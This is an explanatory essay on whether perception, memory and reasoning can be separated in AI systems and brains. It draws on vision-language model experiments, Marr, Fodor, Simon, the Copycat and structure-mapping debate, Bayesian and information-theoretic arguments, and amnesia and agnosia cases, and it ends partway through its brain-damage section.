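# Can perception, memory and reasoning be separated in AI systems? The evidence from brains and machines

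## What it would mean to separate perception, memory and reasoning

Psychologists usually divide intelligent behaviour into abilities that include perception, memory and reasoning, and many engineers divide AI systems in the same way. One component recognises what is in an image and passes the result on, while others store facts or draw conclusions. This design assumes that recognition is a self-contained job. The assumption affects how engineers look for faults, which parts they think they can replace, and what training they pay for. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether recognition is self-contained in the brain.

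A bar chart shows one year's coffee exports from Brazil, Vietnam, Colombia and Ethiopia, and a reader is asked how far the Southeast Asian country was above the average of the other three. The reader has to see the four bars, judge their heights against the axis (say 40, 30, 12 and 8) and match each bar with its label. The chart doesn't show where Vietnam is, so the reader has to remember that, as well as what "average" means. Keeping the four numbers available during the arithmetic requires another kind of memory. The remaining steps are inferences, in which the reader leaves Vietnam out, averages the other three numbers to get 20, and subtracts that from 30 to get 10.

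Now suppose the answer given is 7.5. Averaging all four countries instead of three, a reasoning error, would produce this answer. So would misreading Vietnam's bar as 27.5, a perception error, and doing everything else correctly. An observer who sees only the final answer cannot tell which ability failed.

Researchers disagree on how to classify the failures. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *ChartProbe*, split chart questions into perception (reading the bars), grounding (tying each bar to its label) and simple reasoning (one calculation). They criticize other researchers for counting grounding mistakes as reasoning errors. But *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty chains of reasoning about images, classifies incorrect visual grounding as a perception error. The simplest option is to count matching a printed label to its bar as perception, since everything needed for it is in the image.

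### Definitions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, defines perception as extracting and processing sensory information, memory as storing and retrieving information over time, and reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. Perception in this sense ranges from detecting edges and colours to recognising, counting and locating objects, and even understanding printed words. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) similarly classes misidentified objects, wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations, miscounts and misread text as perceptual errors. Burnell and colleagues concede that the line between surface-level perception and perception that draws on meaning is fuzzy.

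They want to define each ability by what a system accomplishes rather than how, yet they also say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. A correct answer alone is not enough to tell whether pattern matching produced it.

Memory can be divided further into working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds the few items in use at the moment, such as the four export figures. Long-term memory holds facts (where Vietnam is) and past events (seeing last year's chart) for days or decades. Language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, have rough counterparts. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on brains and AI, distinguishes three. Parametric memory is knowledge in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once training stops.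 The context window, the input that the model can process at one time, serves as working memory. An external store sits outside the network, and its operators can update it without retraining the network.

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes how software finds relevant items in an external store and inserts them into the prompt. The store is therefore clearly a distinct part of the system. In the model's weights, however, a fact such as Vietnam's location and a skill such as averaging both sit somewhere in the same mass of numbers, and nobody drew a boundary between them.

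### Three senses of "separate"

People who say perception, memory and reasoning are separable may mean that the system has a separate part for each, that each can be trained separately, or that each can be measured separately. Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the other two.

To say that perception, memory and reasoning are separate parts of a system is to say that each is a module, which does one job and exchanges only limited information with the rest. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system as one with strong wiring within each subsystem and weak wiring between them, and adds that typical modules are specialised and work largely on their own. The wiring test is easy to pass when applied generously, and Salatiello counts the stacked layers of any deep network as a modular structure. Encapsulation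 is a much stricter requirement, under which no information or goals elsewhere in the system can alter how the module works. Some visual illusions seem to show encapsulation, since two equal lines can still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them.

The interface between two parts is whatever one passes to the other. It may be a label, a list of probabilities, a text description or a set of vectors (lists of numbers). For the coffee question, a table of four names and four numbers would be enough. That table would be useless for finding out whether Brazil's bar is darker than the others, because it leaves out the colours. How much information an interface can leave out therefore depends on what people are going to ask.

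Perception and reasoning can be trained separately even in a system that has no separate parts for them. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, on one chart skill at a time. In InternVL-3.5-8B, perception training raised perception scores on bar charts by 49.1 percentage points, grounding training raised grounding by 19.5, and training on simple reasoning raised simple reasoning by 14.9. But the skills were not independent, because grounding training alone cut the same model's simple reasoning by 17.9 points. In another model, Qwen3.5-9B, training on simple reasoning improved grounding more (20.1 points) than training on grounding did (13.0).

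Measuring perception and reasoning separately requires even less, because the network can stay undivided. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a single network describe an image and then reason from its own description. They scored the description, then gave the network a correct one and scored its reasoning. Researchers call the correct description oracle perception, and any errors that remain when the network uses it are errors in reasoning.

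Conversely, a system with plainly distinct parts can produce a score that combines their contributions. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an image-processing network to a language model that had never handled images. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, where guessing gives 12.2%. With the images removed, it still scored 42.3%. Most of the original score came from the language model's knowledge and the wording of the questions, but only the run without images showed this. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about external stores. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

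### The brain

The ventral visual stream is the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, running from primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, through areas V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex in the temporal lobe. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* explains that neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular orientations, some in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline, and inferotemporal neurons can respond to more complex shapes. By the end of the chain, the responses depend on which object is present and change little when its position, size or pose changes. People and macaques can recognise objects shown for less than 100 milliseconds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* calls this rapid ability "core visual object recognition", which is only part of what vision does.

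Perirhinal cortex lies in the medial temporal lobe, next to the end of the stream. *Postnatal Development of the Perirhinal and Parahippocampal Cortices* (Villard, Chareyron and colleagues, 2026) summarises the route in monkeys. Object information passes from the late visual areas to perirhinal cortex, then to the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus, which is central to memory for facts and events. The neighbouring parahippocampal cortex carries mainly spatial information. Feedback connections run the other way at each step. Villard and colleagues describe perirhinal cortex as part of a "memory system" but also credit it with an essential role in perception. *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* (Bachevalier and Weiss, 2026) adds flexible control of behaviour, so an area's traditional label is weak evidence of what it does.

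The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps current goals active and plays a large part in working memory and abstract thought. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* describes its extensive feedback to sensory areas, which dampens distractions and helps select what enters working memory.

Anatomists sort connections in the visual system into feedforward (from areas nearer the eye to later ones), feedback (the reverse) and lateral (within an area). According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, about two-thirds of all possible links between pairs of areas exist, usually in both directions and at similar densities. The review contrasts the view of vision as a hierarchy of stages with the view that many local processors exchange messages until they converge on an interpretation. The wiring is hard to reconcile with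 a narrow interface between recognition and everything else, but it doesn't show what the feedback carries or whether recognition would fail without it.

### Vision-language models

The system that Lee and colleagues built is a convenient one to follow because its parts are so distinct. An image enters a vision encoder, a network of about 400 million weights already trained on images, which produces one vector for each small patch of the picture. An adapter (or projector) of about 50 million weights converts each patch's vector, independently of the others, into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion weights. It receives the converted patches together with the question, processes both as if they were words, and generates an answer token by token. In symbols, with image *x*, question *q* and answer *a*:

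p(a | x, q) = f(a | P(E(x)), emb(q))

E is the encoder, P is the adapter, emb converts the question's words into vectors, and f is the language model. In this design, neither E nor P receives the question, so both are encapsulated in the strict sense, meaning that no question can change how they process the image. The language model can still use their output selectively. The interface can carry far more information than a label, since it passes on a long vector for every patch.

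*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes an open model with the same three parts, assigns "reasoning and generation" to the language model. That describes the design, but where recognition actually takes place has to be tested. Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the adapter's output could already tell object patches from background almost perfectly (0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03, so the object had mostly been picked out before the language model began. By contrast, Khoshnoodi and Bargal left the encoder untouched and adjusted weights elsewhere, and InternVL's perception score on bar charts rose from 36.8% to 85.9%. Some of that gain may be the model learning the expected form of answer, because many of the questions required an exact match. Even so, a good encoder evidently does not guarantee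 a good perception score.

Lee and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model, so training could not change them, and trained only the adapter. Other developers usually train more of the model. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage recipe in which developers train the adapter alone, then the adapter and language model together. Lee and colleagues note that developers of most current models also train the encoder along with the language model. A model may therefore have three named parts that were not trained separately. A few developers train one network on images and text from the start.

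Post-training follows the main training run and takes two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a set of example answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wu and colleagues, for instance, sampled a group of answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the group average.

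Neither method targets perception or reasoning separately unless researchers design it to. In Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples, the image description made up only 2.2% to 2.5% of the tokens, so reasoning dominated what the model learned. When they gave the description more weight, perception improved but reasoning improved less. The two abilities responded to different training signals but shared a limited amount of training.

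### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments, the best known by Jerry Fodor, David Marr and Herbert Simon, can explain the benefits of a division of labour and when to expect one, but they cannot establish that a given brain or network has it.

Brain damage can provide evidence that abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. If damage to an area ruins an ability, the ability needed that area or fibres passing through it. In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs ability A and spares B, and another does the opposite. This is stronger evidence of separation because it is hard to argue that B was simply the easier task. Lesions can also test whether two regions work together. *Neural circuitry for rat recognition memory* describes a method in which experimenters damage perirhinal cortex in one hemisphere and medial prefrontal cortex in the other, so that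 neither hemisphere has a complete circuit. They compare these rats with others whose two lesions are in the same hemisphere. If only the crossed lesions impair memory, the two regions have to work together. However, a damaged brain that has had time to adapt may do a task differently from an intact one.

Recordings show what information is present in a brain area and when it arrives. Decoding, which means predicting what an animal sees or chooses from its neural activity, does not by itself show that the animal uses that information. Combining recordings with an intervention gives stronger evidence. *Prefrontal working memory signal controls phase-coded information within extrastriate cortex* (Parto-Dezfouli, Vanegas and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in two macaques, working memory strengthened the visual information carried by the timing of impulses in visual area V4. Inactivating part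 of prefrontal cortex with a drug showed that this boost depended on prefrontal signals. This is good evidence that a frontal area influences a visual one, but it does not establish whether the monkeys needed that influence to recognise anything.

Experiments on AI models allow much tighter control, because a researcher can replace the image with a correct description, retrain one part or rerun the same network on the same question. But a complete description is hard to define for real-world images, as Wu and colleagues point out. They chose Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles because text can capture everything relevant in them. Replacing the image with a description, known as oracle perception, therefore works best on tasks where a narrow interface loses the least information.

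Comparisons between architectures can measure the gains and losses from separation if the models have similar data, size and training, but they seldom did in past comparisons. Lee and colleagues warn that their largest models used different training settings from the smaller ones, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

Systems in use face demands on speed and cost, as well as unforeseen situations, which laboratory tests tend to leave out. They are also the hardest to interpret. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing such systems whole, partly because companies often don't disclose how they work and partly because the components may be hard to separate. If a modular product works, its design is adequate for that job, but an integrated design might have done better.

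## Theoretical arguments for and against a separate recognition module

In the early 1970s many computer-vision researchers believed that recognising objects was so hard that a program would need every kind of knowledge it could get. One program found the telephone in a picture of an office by using the knowledge that telephones are black and sit on desks. David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, thought these researchers had badly underestimated how much a visual system can work out from the image alone. His account of vision became a standard argument for treating perception as separate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made another argument, about the mind as a whole, and Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, gave a reason to expect separate parts in any complex system.

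### Marr's stages of vision

Marr's *Representing Visual Information* (1977) divides vision into three successive descriptions. The primal sketch records where brightness changes in the image and how the resulting edges, bars and blobs are arranged. The 2½-D sketch gives the depth and orientation of each visible surface from the viewer's position. The 3-D model describes an object's shape in coordinates fixed to the object. A mug has different 2½-D sketches from the side and from above but the same 3-D model, which makes the model useful for recognition. Marr thought that the form of the early descriptions depends mostly on what can be computed from an image, and that the needs of recognition can shape only the later ones.

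Some of Marr's evidence came from patterns of random dots. If an experimenter copies a field of dots, rotates the copy slightly and lays it over the original, people immediately see a swirl. Marr describes a simple procedure, devised by Kent Stevens, that matches human performance on such patterns. It joins each dot to its near neighbours with imaginary lines, tallies the orientations of the lines in each neighbourhood, and picks the most common one. Every step uses only nearby dots, so the procedure needs no knowledge of the whole pattern or of what it might depict.

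Bela Julesz's random-dot stereograms showed the same for depth. Each eye receives a field of random dots, and the two fields are identical except that a central square is shifted sideways in one of them. Neither image contains anything recognisable, yet a viewer using both eyes sees a square floating above the background. Marr reasoned that if a process still works well when experimenters isolate it from other information, it cannot depend on complicated interactions with the rest of the system. He also thought there was a good reason for this independence. When every part of a system depends on every other, a small improvement to one part requires compensating changes everywhere else, which makes the system very hard to improve, whether by engineering or natural selection.

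Marr allowed for weak interactions between modules. He once correctly identified a brown blob quivering among his lettuces as a rabbit, although he could not see enough to tell. The dot experiments show only that a process can run alone, not that it does so in ordinary sight.

A more basic difficulty for a recognition module is that it needs its own memory. The processes that Marr could isolate compute depth, motion and surface shape, but they don't identify an object as a rabbit. To do that, a system has to compare the object's shape with shapes it has encountered before. Marr's best evidence therefore supports a separate early stage of vision much more strongly than it supports a module that takes in images and outputs the names of objects.

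### Fodor's encapsulated input systems

Fodor's (1985) *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* argues against the "New Look" psychologists, who held that perception and thought are continuous. They had good reason to say that perception involves inference, because many different scenes can produce the same image in the eye and the visual system has to settle on one. Fodor accepted this but denied that perception must therefore be able to draw on everything a person knows. A module can make inferences from a small set of its own assumptions without access to the rest of what the person knows.

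The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes Fodor's claim that the data that bear on a perceptual hypothesis include "considerably less than the organism may know". His standard example of this encapsulation was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. Encapsulation presumably benefits an animal, because perception shaped by its hopes and expectations would be least reliable when a predator appeared unexpectedly.

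Fodor treated only perception as modular. He thought the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, were not modular at all, because almost any fact can turn out to be relevant to almost any belief. An engineer who cites him for a separate recognition module therefore can't also cite him for dividing the rest of the system into memory and reasoning parts.

If an illusion persists after the viewer has measured the lines, one belief has failed to correct one percept, but other beliefs might still correct what people see. Vision could also be encapsulated from moment to moment and still change slowly. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966), in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*, found that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion differed greatly between societies and that some groups were barely susceptible to it. If that is right, years of experience can retrain the visual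 system even though a belief cannot overrule it, and vision would be a separate part that is not trained separately. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, dispute the cultural explanation, partly because other animals are also susceptible to the illusion.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. If he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on. Assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

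The estimate is wrong, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains in notes for an MIT course. Simon multiplied three ratios, one of which was the work lost per interruption, when he needed the work lost per completed assembly. The correct method goes up one part at a time. Let *p* be the chance of interruption and *S*ₖ the average number of steps it takes to get *k* parts together. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, and each attempt needs a fresh set of *k* − 1 assembled parts, so

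*S*ₖ = (*S*ₖ₋₁ + 1) / (1 − *p*), which gives *S*ₖ = [(1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1] / *p*.

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps for his 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in all, which makes him 1,973 times as fast.

That is still an enormous advantage, but it depends heavily on how often the telephone interrupts the watchmakers. With *p* = 0.001, the same formula makes Hora only about 1.5 times as fast. The parable is about systems that grow by accumulating parts under constant threat of collapse, as Simon thought organisms did. Developers who train a neural network adjust all its weights a little at a time and can save their progress, so an interruption need not destroy their work as it does Tempus's. Saltzer also warns against reading the paper as advice to start with a hierarchy. A hierarchy can rule out a function that the system turns out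 to need, and the right one can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Even where the argument works, it favours stable subassemblies of some kind, and separating recognition from reasoning is only one way to form them.

Simon's idea of near-decomposability is more useful here. He pictures a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustration, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 if they share a room, and 1 or 2 if they don't. Within hours each room settles at its own temperature, almost regardless of the others. Over days the rooms affect one another, but by then one thermometer per room is enough to predict how their temperatures will change.

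If recognition and reasoning were like two of these rooms, researchers could study each alone over short periods, and each would need only a brief summary of the other. It is doubtful that any brief summary of a picture is as good as a thermometer reading, since a later question may depend on a single detail. Paul Cilliers raises a related worry in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He finds the assumption "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. Simon admitted that he could not say how far the world is hierarchical and how far it only seems so because people fail to notice or understand the parts that are not.

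### The case against a ready-made representation

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that perceptual processes cannot be separated from the rest of cognition. Much AI research of the time began with descriptions that programmers had written by hand. Researchers could defend this by saying that a "representation module" would one day supply such descriptions automatically. Chalmers and colleagues conclude that no such module is possible "even in principle", because it would require separating perception from the rest of cognition.

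Their argument concerns high-level perception, which they take to range from recognising objects to grasping abstract relations and understanding whole situations. They say they have little to offer on low-level perception. The argument therefore mostly leaves out the dots and surfaces Marr studied, and starts roughly where his evidence ends.

Chalmers and colleagues start from the observation that people can perceive the same data differently depending on the context and their own state. In one of their examples, someone comparing DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that come apart, while someone comparing it to a computer program thinks of coded instructions that a cell carries out. Neither description is the correct one in general, so a module that had to describe DNA before the purpose of the description was set would have no basis for choosing between them. They conclude that building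 representations and using them must interact continually.

They make the same complaint about BACON, a program Simon helped to write, which rediscovered Kepler's third law, relating a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies: A Review*, Burns (1995) summarises the objection by saying that BACON was given the appropriate data, but the key to Kepler's achievement was identifying which data were appropriate. Chalmers and colleagues call it a "somewhat hollow" victory when a program finds an analogy between two situations because a programmer has already given it matching structures. *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System* quotes this remark with approval.

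This is a strong criticism of programs that claimed to model discovery, but it doesn't prove that a separate module is impossible in principle. A module that doesn't know the purpose could pass on a very rich description and leave the selecting to whatever uses it. Chalmers and colleagues come close to granting this when they say that people probably do have a single rich representation of DNA in long-term memory and draw on different facets of it in different contexts. They replied that existing analogy programs relied on small representations containing just the relevant facts, and that feeding them everything would require a radical redesign. That was a fair point about software in 1992, but it does not rule out such a redesign.

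### Copycat and the structure-mapping reply

Copycat, which Douglas Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell between 1983 and 1990, was meant to show how a program could work without a separate recognition module. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" A solver who reads aabbcc as six letters will change the last one and answer aabbcd. One who reads it as three pairs, to match the three letters of abc, will answer aabbdd. Most people prefer the second answer, and the reason to read aabbcc as pairs comes from comparing it with abc.

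The program begins with little more than the letters and their order. It runs small pieces of code, called codelets, at random from a pool, some with higher probability than others. One codelet might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same and add another codelet to the pool to group them. Others propose a correspondence between the c in abc and the pair cc, or a rule such as "replace the last item with its successor". As Burns explains, each codelet that runs can change the chances of the others running. A number called the temperature falls as a coherent interpretation forms, and this makes existing structures harder to break up.

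If the string is xyz, the rule fails because z has no successor. The temperature rises again and Copycat dismantles part of what it has built. On some runs it then reads xyz backwards from z, as a series of predecessors, and answers wyz. It can replace "successor" with "predecessor" because the two are linked in the Slipnet, its built-in network of related concepts. Copycat changed its description of the string because it could not apply the rule to the first one.

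Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agree that building a representation and using it affect each other, but see no reason to conclude that the two are a single process. Breathing and circulation depend on each other completely, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by treating them as separate systems. Chalmers and colleagues had attacked the idea that perception finishes before thought begins. Forbus and colleagues don't defend that idea either, and think instead that separate processes take turns.

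Their own program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), compares two descriptions made of statements such as "the pressure here is greater than the pressure there". It pairs statements that express the same relation, then discards pairings that would match one item with two, or match two statements without matching the things they are about. It combines the remaining pairs into a few overall interpretations and prefers those that preserve a large connected system of relations. Finally, when a fact appears in only one description, SME proposes a counterpart in the other.

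In a larger program called PHINEAS, SME helped build representations as well as compare them. PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick is put in cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched temperature with pressure and proposed an unknown process analogous to liquid flow. The original description did not specify what played the part of the pipe, so PHINEAS used its background knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid around it. It then extended the analogy and tested the result against the original observations. PHINEAS added to its representation in response to the comparison, but SME remained a separate component that other programs also used.

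I take this to be enough to refute the claim of inseparability in principle.

 

Forbus and colleagues add that Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat divides it into parts that build representations and parts that compare them. They also argue that the charge of hand-coding applies to Copycat too, since its designers chose in advance all 41 substitutions it can make between concepts. Given "abc is to abd as Mercury, Venus, Earth is to..." and a choice between "Mercury, Venus, Mars" and "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter", Copycat could not answer unless someone had already linked "closer to the sun" with "earlier in the alphabet". SME could align the two orderings using only facts about each domain.

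Neither side had much empirical evidence, though, because neither program processed sensory input. Copycat works with the identities of letters and has no access to their shapes, so it cannot detect that a flipped b looks like a p. PHINEAS started from a description of the brick in words and symbols. For the same reason, Burns doubts that anyone can tell how much of the success of Hofstadter's programs comes from leaving the hard problems to low-level perception. Forbus and colleagues concede that one strict sequence had failed in practice. Vision researchers in the 1970s built "scene analysis" modules designed for perfect line drawings, which in retrospect was unrealistic. Morrison and Dietrich (1995) had already called the dispute a "mistaken fight" in the subtitle of *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*.

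### Whether beliefs alter perception

Forbus and colleagues also discuss an experiment with an ambiguous drawing of a creature whose hand has three clear prongs and a bump. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, and people who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues suggest that early vision produces only a set of bumps, and that the comparison then determines how to group them. But the experiment recorded what people said, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison changed how the hand looked to them or only how they described it.

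Psychologists have disagreed about the same ambiguity in many studies, including some that reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, argued that none of the reported effects was convincing evidence that beliefs, desires or emotions change what people see. They listed six recurring faults. Researchers seldom tested conditions in which a real effect should disappear, and they often mistook a change in judgement for a change in appearance. Participants could guess what the experimenter wanted. In other studies, the images differed in simple features such as brightness, people directed their attention differently, or the effect was on memory and recognition rather than sight.

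People wearing a heavy backpack may judge a hill to be steeper because they guess the purpose of the experiment. Durgin and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, told some participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity. Given this explanation for the weight, they did not judge the hill to be steeper than participants without a backpack did.

Firestone and Scholl also tested an earlier finding that people who recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker. They had people rate the room's brightness by choosing among patches of grey. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the two distortions would cancel out. The difference in ratings remained, so it could not have come from how the room looked.

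Lupyan (2016), in *Not Even Wrong*, replied that an effect should not be dismissed as "just" attention or "just" memory, since attention may be how knowledge changes what people see. Lupyan and Ward (2013), in *Language Can Boost Otherwise Unseen Objects into Visual Awareness*, had reported an effect that is harder to attribute to judgement. They showed a picture to one eye and hid it from awareness by showing a flickering pattern to the other. Hearing the name of the pictured object beforehand made people better at detecting whether any picture was there.

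Clarke (2020) argues that even genuine effects of belief on perception need not conflict with encapsulation. A perceptual system could consist entirely of encapsulated modules and still respond to beliefs, for example if beliefs influenced which input a module received. Whether beliefs can do this matters more to a system designer than what counts as "perception", because a visual component that takes instructions about where to look is different from one that doesn't, even if both process what they look at in the same way.

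### When a boundary costs nothing

Suppose someone scrawls a three-letter word. The outer letters are clearly T and E, and the middle one could be an H or an A. The context makes H much more probable, say 0.95 against 0.05, because THE is a common word. The shape slightly favours A. Its likelihood, meaning how probable a mark like this would be if the writer had intended each letter, is 0.45 for H and 0.55 for A in relative terms. Bayes' rule multiplies the two sources of evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1:

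p(H | shape, context) = (0.95 × 0.45) / (0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55) = 0.4275 / 0.455 ≈ 0.94.

A recognition module that has no access to the context and outputs only its best guess will output "A", and a reader who trusts it will be wrong. If the module passes on both likelihoods, a separate part can multiply them by the probabilities from the context and reach 0.94 for H, the same answer a single merged system would give. The module remains fully encapsulated, because the neighbouring letters did not affect how it processed the mark.

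A reader who receives only the label can do somewhat better if they know how often the module makes mistakes. Suppose it reports "A" for 10% of Hs and 90% of As. In this context, when the label is "A", the probability of H is about 0.68. But the label doesn't distinguish a doubtful A from a clear one, so the reader must give the same answer for every mark labeled "A". For a nearly perfect A, with likelihoods of 0.01 for H and 0.99 for A, the full calculation would put the probability of H at about 0.16.

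More generally, for a letter *y*, a shape *x* and a context *c*,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | c) × p(x | y),

provided that the context reveals nothing further about the shape once the letter is known. Under that condition the boundary costs nothing, as long as the module reports a likelihood for every letter that might matter. The condition can fail. If the rest of the page shows that this writer's Hs always lean together at the top, the context changes how the mark itself should be read. The module then needs access to the page, or has to pass on a fuller description of the shape. The formula also leaves open where the multiplication happens, so signals of prior expectation in a visual area would not by themselves show that vision and reasoning are one mechanism.

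Information theory gives a general limit on what a boundary can preserve. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *X* an image and *Z* a description made from the image alone. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

Processing an image cannot add information about the answer, *Y*, and reasoning cannot recover from the description what the describer left out. The description contains as much information about *Y* as the image does when it keeps everything in the image that bears on *Y*. The table of coffee exports did this for questions about averages but not for questions about colours.

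The cost becomes clear when the describer doesn't know which question is coming. Take a scene with eight independent yes/no attributes, such as whether the door is open and whether the lamp is on, each equally likely to be yes or no. A describer reports three of them, and then someone asks about one of the eight at random. With probability 3/8 the report contains the answer, and otherwise the reasoner has to toss a coin. Its expected accuracy is

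3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 1/2 = 0.6875,

or about 0.69, however well it reasons. A describer who knows the question can send a single bit and the reasoner will always be right.

The describer can do slightly better with the same three bits by dividing the attributes into groups of three, three and two, then reporting the majority answer in each group of three and one attribute from the pair. This raises the expected accuracy to 0.75. To guarantee a correct answer without knowing the question, the describer must send all eight bits. Telling the describer the question takes three bits, enough to specify one attribute out of eight, and sending the answer back takes one more. But with 1,024 attributes, the exchange takes 11 bits, while a complete description takes 1,024.

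Chalmers and colleagues were right that a good description depends on its purpose whenever the interface is too narrow to carry everything. They treated this as the same claim as saying that the describer and the reasoner must be one mechanism, but these examples show that the two can be separate. A system with distinct parts can integrate shape with context, or an image with a question, if enough information passes between the parts or if the question reaches the part that processes the image. A two-stage pipeline that writes a short caption before anyone asks a question meets neither condition.

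A wider channel between the modules does not fully solve the problem, because the inequality ignores the computation needed to use the information. A module that passed on the raw image would lose no information, but it would leave all the recognition to the next module. The vision encoder described earlier is a compromise between passing on the raw image and passing on a narrow summary, since it sends a long vector for every patch without seeing the question. Its training determines whether those vectors keep the details that a later question needs, in a form the language model can use.

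## Brain damage and what it shows about perception, memory and reasoning

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. Afterwards H.M. could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still seemed to see, speak and think normally. Barense and Lee (2021) describe this pattern in *Perception and memory in the medial temporal lobe* as a cornerstone of the view that the brain is modular, with different regions for different abilities. Marr and Fodor had given reasons to expect separate parts, and patients like H.M. can show whether one ability survives the loss of another.

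### The logic of double dissociation

If a brain injury leaves a patient able to name objects but unable to learn a list of words, the reason may be that learning the list is harder, not that the injury destroyed a memory part and missed a perception part. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, a healthy brain has 100 units of it, and naming takes 40 units while list learning takes 70. An injury that leaves 50 units will prevent list learning but not naming, even though this brain has no separate part for either.

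Losing any amount of that resource could never leave a patient able to learn the list but unable to name the objects, because learning the list takes more of it. A second patient with that pattern rules out this explanation and completes the double dissociation.

Brain damage can impair two abilities separately even if they don't depend on separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut studied a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. It had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, yet damage in one place impaired abstract words more, and damage elsewhere impaired concrete words more, because some connections mattered more for one kind of word. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size varied in their effects, which is a reason for caution about theories that rest on one or two patients.

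### Amnesia and agnosia

According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, Scoville removed the front two-thirds of H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides, along with the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus and the amygdala. The psychologist Brenda Milner tested H.M. and found a severe loss of memory for events after the operation and a partial loss for those before it. His early memories and technical skills appeared normal.

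A later patient, K.C., lost almost all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he could not relive any event from his own life but still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident. His visual perception, working memory and general intellect were intact. Neither man lost the stored knowledge that lets a person recognise a telephone as a telephone. Amnesia therefore shows that people can lose the ability to form and relive certain memories while still perceiving normally, but it doesn't show whether recognition can be separated from the memory it depends on.

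People with visual agnosia have roughly the opposite problem. They can detect light, colour and edges, but they fail to recognise objects by sight. Jane Riddoch and Glyn Humphreys (1987), in *A Case of Integrative Visual Agnosia*, described H.J.A., whose stroke had damaged the back of both hemispheres. He could copy a drawing line by line without recognising what it showed. Yet he could describe objects in detail and draw them recognisably from memory, so he still knew what they looked like. He recognised silhouettes more easily than line drawings, which have more internal detail, and Riddoch and Humphreys concluded that he had trouble combining the parts of an object into a whole.

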